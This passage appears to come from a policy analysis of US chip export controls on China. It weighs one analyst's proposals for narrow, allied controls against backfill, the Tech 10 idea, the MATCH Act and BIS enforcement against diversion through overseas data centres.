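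Chinese retaliation can also hurt American companies that do not sell to China. Triolo blames US technology controls for China's decision in April 2025 to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and magnets. But China announced the requirement two days after Trump unveiled sweeping tariffs, so the tariffs were probably the more immediate cause.

### Gaps in narrow rules

Supporters of broader controls reply that China exploits whatever the rules leave out. Scissors and Wong (2026) complain in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington is "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". The standard example is Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which have slowed links.

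That gap came more from a badly chosen threshold, which BIS later dropped, than from the rule being narrow. The H20 was harder to deal with because it complied with the revised rules but turned out to be very good at running finished AI models, a use that Triolo says was becoming more important. A panel of engineers might have spotted both problems sooner, although some would probably have worked for companies that wanted to sell the chips.

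Gaps in the Entity List are harder to close without hurting legitimate trade. Crosignani and colleagues describe how BIS often lists more subsidiaries months later, after finding that they could buy technology for the same parent. In September 2025 the US government extended the restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this Affiliates Rule within weeks, as part of a trade truce with China. The rule would have made evasion harder but also cut off subsidiaries that had nothing to do with sensitive technology.

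## Working with allies and enforcing the rules

Manuel has argued since 2019 that the United States should restrict technology jointly with its allies, because even a well-drafted American rule achieves little if China can buy the same technology elsewhere.

Her original evidence was about investment. Manuel and colleagues wrote that Chinese investment in Indian technology companies had "spiked" after the United States made it harder for China to invest in American ones. They cited figures showing that Chinese investment in Indian start-ups rose from $600 million in 2016 to $5.5 billion in 2018. They saw the same pattern in Germany until it tightened its own rules in late 2018.

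These figures are weak evidence of diversion. Congress passed FIRRMA only in August 2018, although US reviews had become stricter before that. Chinese investment in the United States fell by about 90% from $49 billion over the same two years, according to the paper, so India's gain equals only about a ninth of the American loss. Beijing had also begun restricting its companies' spending abroad in late 2016, so some of the money probably never left China.

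In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit on whose board she sat, Manuel said the Trump administration had imposed tough controls on semiconductors without asking allies to do the same, "so the Chinese just buy them from Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, elsewhere". The interview is undated but probably from spring 2021, since she described two bills from that time as going through Congress. Her criticism was a little unfair, because the administration had pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch withheld the licence.

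Manuel wanted the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to have identical controls on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, especially where the chips had military uses. She wanted to keep cooperating with China on "second and third-generation stuff" because China was a good market for all four countries.

### How backfill works

Suppose a Chinese factory wants a machine that etches circuits into silicon. It tries to order one from Lam Research in California, but BIS refuses the licence. Tokyo Electron in Japan also makes etching machines and can take the order if Japanese law allows the sale. The factory then makes the same chips, perhaps after some months of delay. Lam has lost a sale, its Japanese rival has more money for research, and the US government can no longer put pressure on the factory by cutting off Lam's spare parts.

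If Japan has the same rule, the factory must use older machines or buy from a Chinese manufacturer. Joint controls therefore remove the easiest alternative, buying from Japan, but China still has an incentive to build its own equipment.

Backfill is only possible where a foreign company has a comparable product. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* says the October 2022 rules identified 11 types of advanced equipment for which there was no foreign substitute for US technology. The United States could restrict those machines on its own, at least until foreign companies learned to make them. It could not restrict lithography machines on its own, because the leading companies are Dutch and Japanese. Manuel did not distinguish between these cases, but her argument is strong only for machines that foreign companies can also supply.

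### The Tech 10

In 2019, Manuel and colleagues proposed the Tech 10, a group whose founding members would be the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and Israel. More countries could join later if they accepted the same standards.

The members would share intelligence and coordinate narrow export controls, investment restrictions and cybersecurity. They would also discuss pooling money and talent for basic research on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, and would work with companies and universities on norms for using AI safely. Ministries of technology, defence and intelligence could lead the regular meetings, with trade and foreign ministries joining when needed.

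The list of members left out the Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, which was a serious flaw for chip controls. In 2021, Manuel told The Wire China that a working group on semiconductors might include both, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan. A group on AI standards would have different members. She wanted a "flexible structure" of closed-door meetings among officials, technology leaders and academics, not "a cumbersome new international organization". She also credited Martijn Rasser and Richard Fontaine of CNAS with calling for such a group.

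There is a good case for a smaller, looser group than the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main existing forum for export controls, which has more than 40 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus. Just Security argues that its inability to keep up has pushed the United States and its main allies to set controls outside it. But a flexible group has no obvious way to stop a member that would rather keep selling, and Manuel has not said how the Tech 10 would deal with such a member.

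### Taiwan and TSMC

Manuel treats Taiwan as a partner in making chips as well as in controlling their export. Soon after President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips, she told The Washington Times (2025) that bringing the whole supply chain back to American companies was "unfeasible in the short and medium terms". She said that American companies had neglected manufacturing because its profit margins were low, and that the United States should be partnering with TSMC.

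She had given a more practical reason in the National Committee interview. Most experts in running chip factories live in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and she thought large-scale production at home would leave the United States short of about 200,000 workers. She did want some factories in America, for the most advanced chips and for those used in defence and intelligence.

Her position is compatible with TSMC building factories in the United States. The company's Arizona factory had reportedly begun producing 4-nanometre chips the month before she spoke, with support from a $6.6 billion federal incentive. The harder problem is that about 90% of the world's leading-edge production is in Taiwan, within reach of China's military.

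In 2021 Manuel worried that chip controls could increase the danger to Taiwan. She asked whether Beijing would want to "quarantine or strangle" Taiwan to get access to chips if the United States kept restricting what TSMC could sell to China. A blockade would be a poor way to get them, since TSMC depends on foreign machines and materials. But controls reduce what China would lose if TSMC stopped production, so her worry is reasonable even if the motive she described is unlikely.

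Controls can also fail at TSMC. The Washington Times, citing Reuters, reports that the Commerce Department ordered the company in November 2024 to stop shipping advanced chips to Chinese customers, after one of its chips was found in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC helped the US government find the leak by telling the department about the chip, but the chip had already reached Huawei.

### What the allies agreed to

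The United States did not follow Manuel's advice in October 2022, when it acted alone. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because the US government wanted to show its allies that it would accept the costs it was asking them to bear.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed to their own controls in January 2023. The agreement included a ban on sending China the most advanced immersion lithography machines, which are one step less advanced than the machines ASML already could not sell there. The Dutch government published its plans on 9 March, according to JD Supra. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, almost eleven months after the American rules.

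The private negotiations among three countries were close to the working group that Manuel had sketched, and involved far fewer countries than the Tech 10. Their outcome supports her view that allies would join. But the allies joined after the United States had acted, and waiting for them would have given Chinese companies more time to stockpile. The MIT Center for International Studies notes that exports of chipmaking equipment to China surged before the 2023 cooperation. For machines with no foreign substitute, it was probably better to act first and negotiate afterwards.

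Gaps remained after the agreement. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) compares US and allied law on four types of export control: those on listed goods, particular buyers, particular uses, and services such as maintenance. Servicing matters because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. The Vandenberg Coalition, which wants tighter controls, points out in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) that China has imported hundreds of immersion lithography machines that still depend on servicing by ASML. A ban on new sales does not stop China from using those machines.

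The export controls also have a gap in their coverage of parts for chipmaking machines. At Aspen in 2024, the moderator asked Estevez what more he wanted from Japan and the Netherlands. Estevez replied that other countries made key components of the machines, so he was talking to many governments.

He also said that some allies hesitated because they feared Chinese retaliation, though they shared the American concern about AI in China's military. They believed that the United States could absorb more retaliation than they could, and he said they were "probably right about that".

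In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers that used its simple, cheap chips faced shortages. The dispute was mainly about control of the company, although the US Affiliates Rule, announced the day before the Dutch acted, would also have covered Nexperia. Tan (2026) concludes in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* that unilateral controls leave allies "to fend for themselves".

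This is a better argument for the Tech 10 than the one about Indian start-ups. If allies expect to face retaliation alone, they have good reason to refuse new controls. A group that promised to share the costs of retaliation could change that, but Manuel's proposal did not include such a promise.

### The MATCH Act

The US government has since become less patient. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that other countries could not be allowed to "undermine US export controls by backfilling" and threatened unilateral action (van Gerven, 2025, *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*). By then the Dutch had tightened their own rules several times.

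Congress is considering the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment and its servicing. After that, the United States would impose the restrictions itself through the foreign direct product rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that this is possible because ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines all rely on some American technology. If the companies disobeyed, the US government could cut them off from that technology, fine them or seize assets. The Senate version puts more weight on incentives for allies, while the House version is more willing to force them to comply.

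The original House bill also contained new countrywide restrictions, and its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a softer version after industry objected, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The Next Web reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on 22 April 2026. Supporters are now trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and expect a final vote before the end-of-year recess, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

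The Dutch strongly oppose the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Both remarks appear in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, saying that allies should agree on controls through discussion.

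The Dutch have a lot of money at stake. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

In 2021 Manuel wanted the same controls on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment, and the bill's goal is close to that, though its method is very different from meetings of like-minded governments. The bill may also cover more equipment than she would. Factories use immersion lithography machines for both advanced and ordinary chips, so it isn't clear whether she would count them as "the most advanced equipment".

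Supporters of the bill can reasonably argue that more than three years of persuasion have not closed the gaps. The threat might also succeed without the United States carrying it out, but enforcement would be difficult if it had to. Just Security says the foreign direct product rule has had limited effect where allies did not cooperate, and the US government can't inspect a Dutch company's service work in China without help. Foreign toolmakers would also have a reason to replace their American parts.

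Biegun warned at Aspen in 2024 that American companies would gain nothing if European, Japanese or Korean companies took their place in the market. He also thought that tariffs on all trading partners would make it very hard to enlist those same countries in controls on China.

Manuel's demands for narrow controls and joint controls support each other. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that the Cold War controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged countries to defect. A short list of machines with a clear military purpose would be easier for the Dutch to accept than a long one that Congress can keep extending.

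### Enforcement

Manuel has no known developed position on enforcement. Her proposal that the Tech 10 share intelligence comes closest. The published descriptions of her 2025 Hoover interview and the 2024 CSIS podcast *Navigating National Security in the age of AI* do not mention export controls.

Much of the problem is diversion through third countries. A company in Southeast Asia can buy AI servers legally, then resell them to a Chinese customer or rent out the computing power. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of supplying Chinese customers with Nvidia's technology. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed an Entity List designation for months. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after leaks turned the case into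 a scandal.

BIS has long been short of resources. Estevez said at Aspen that its budget had been flat since 2010 and that its computer system could not easily show which licences it had granted to a company in a given year. Better funding would help BIS find suspicious buyers, but if the reports about Megaspeed are right, BIS had already identified that company and decisions higher up caused the delay.

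The government took its biggest recent step against diversion on 15 November, when BIS (2026) released a rule that it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. The rule has been in force since 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, if the exporters know about those customers.

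The threshold is a combined computing power score of 12 million, which equals roughly 760 H200s. That is well under half the number of chips DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model, each of which was about as fast as an H200. The rule therefore covers serious AI training but not small rentals. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites, because BIS counts the combined computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

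The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of what BIS calls "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, as are the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption for American companies makes the rule easier to administer, but it gives them an advantage over local competitors, which may make the five governments less willing to help.

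Rhodium Group estimates that tight enforcement could double the American lead over China in total computing power in 2027, from six times to twelve times. That scenario also assumes that the United States withdraws its H200 licences, so enforcement alone would achieve less.

None of the five countries was among the Tech 10's founding members or in Manuel's semiconductor working group. She chose countries that develop or make advanced technology, which are the right ones for preventing backfill, but stopping diversion also requires help from countries that mainly buy chips and host data centres. For now the United States is relying on pressure, using the November rule to threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.
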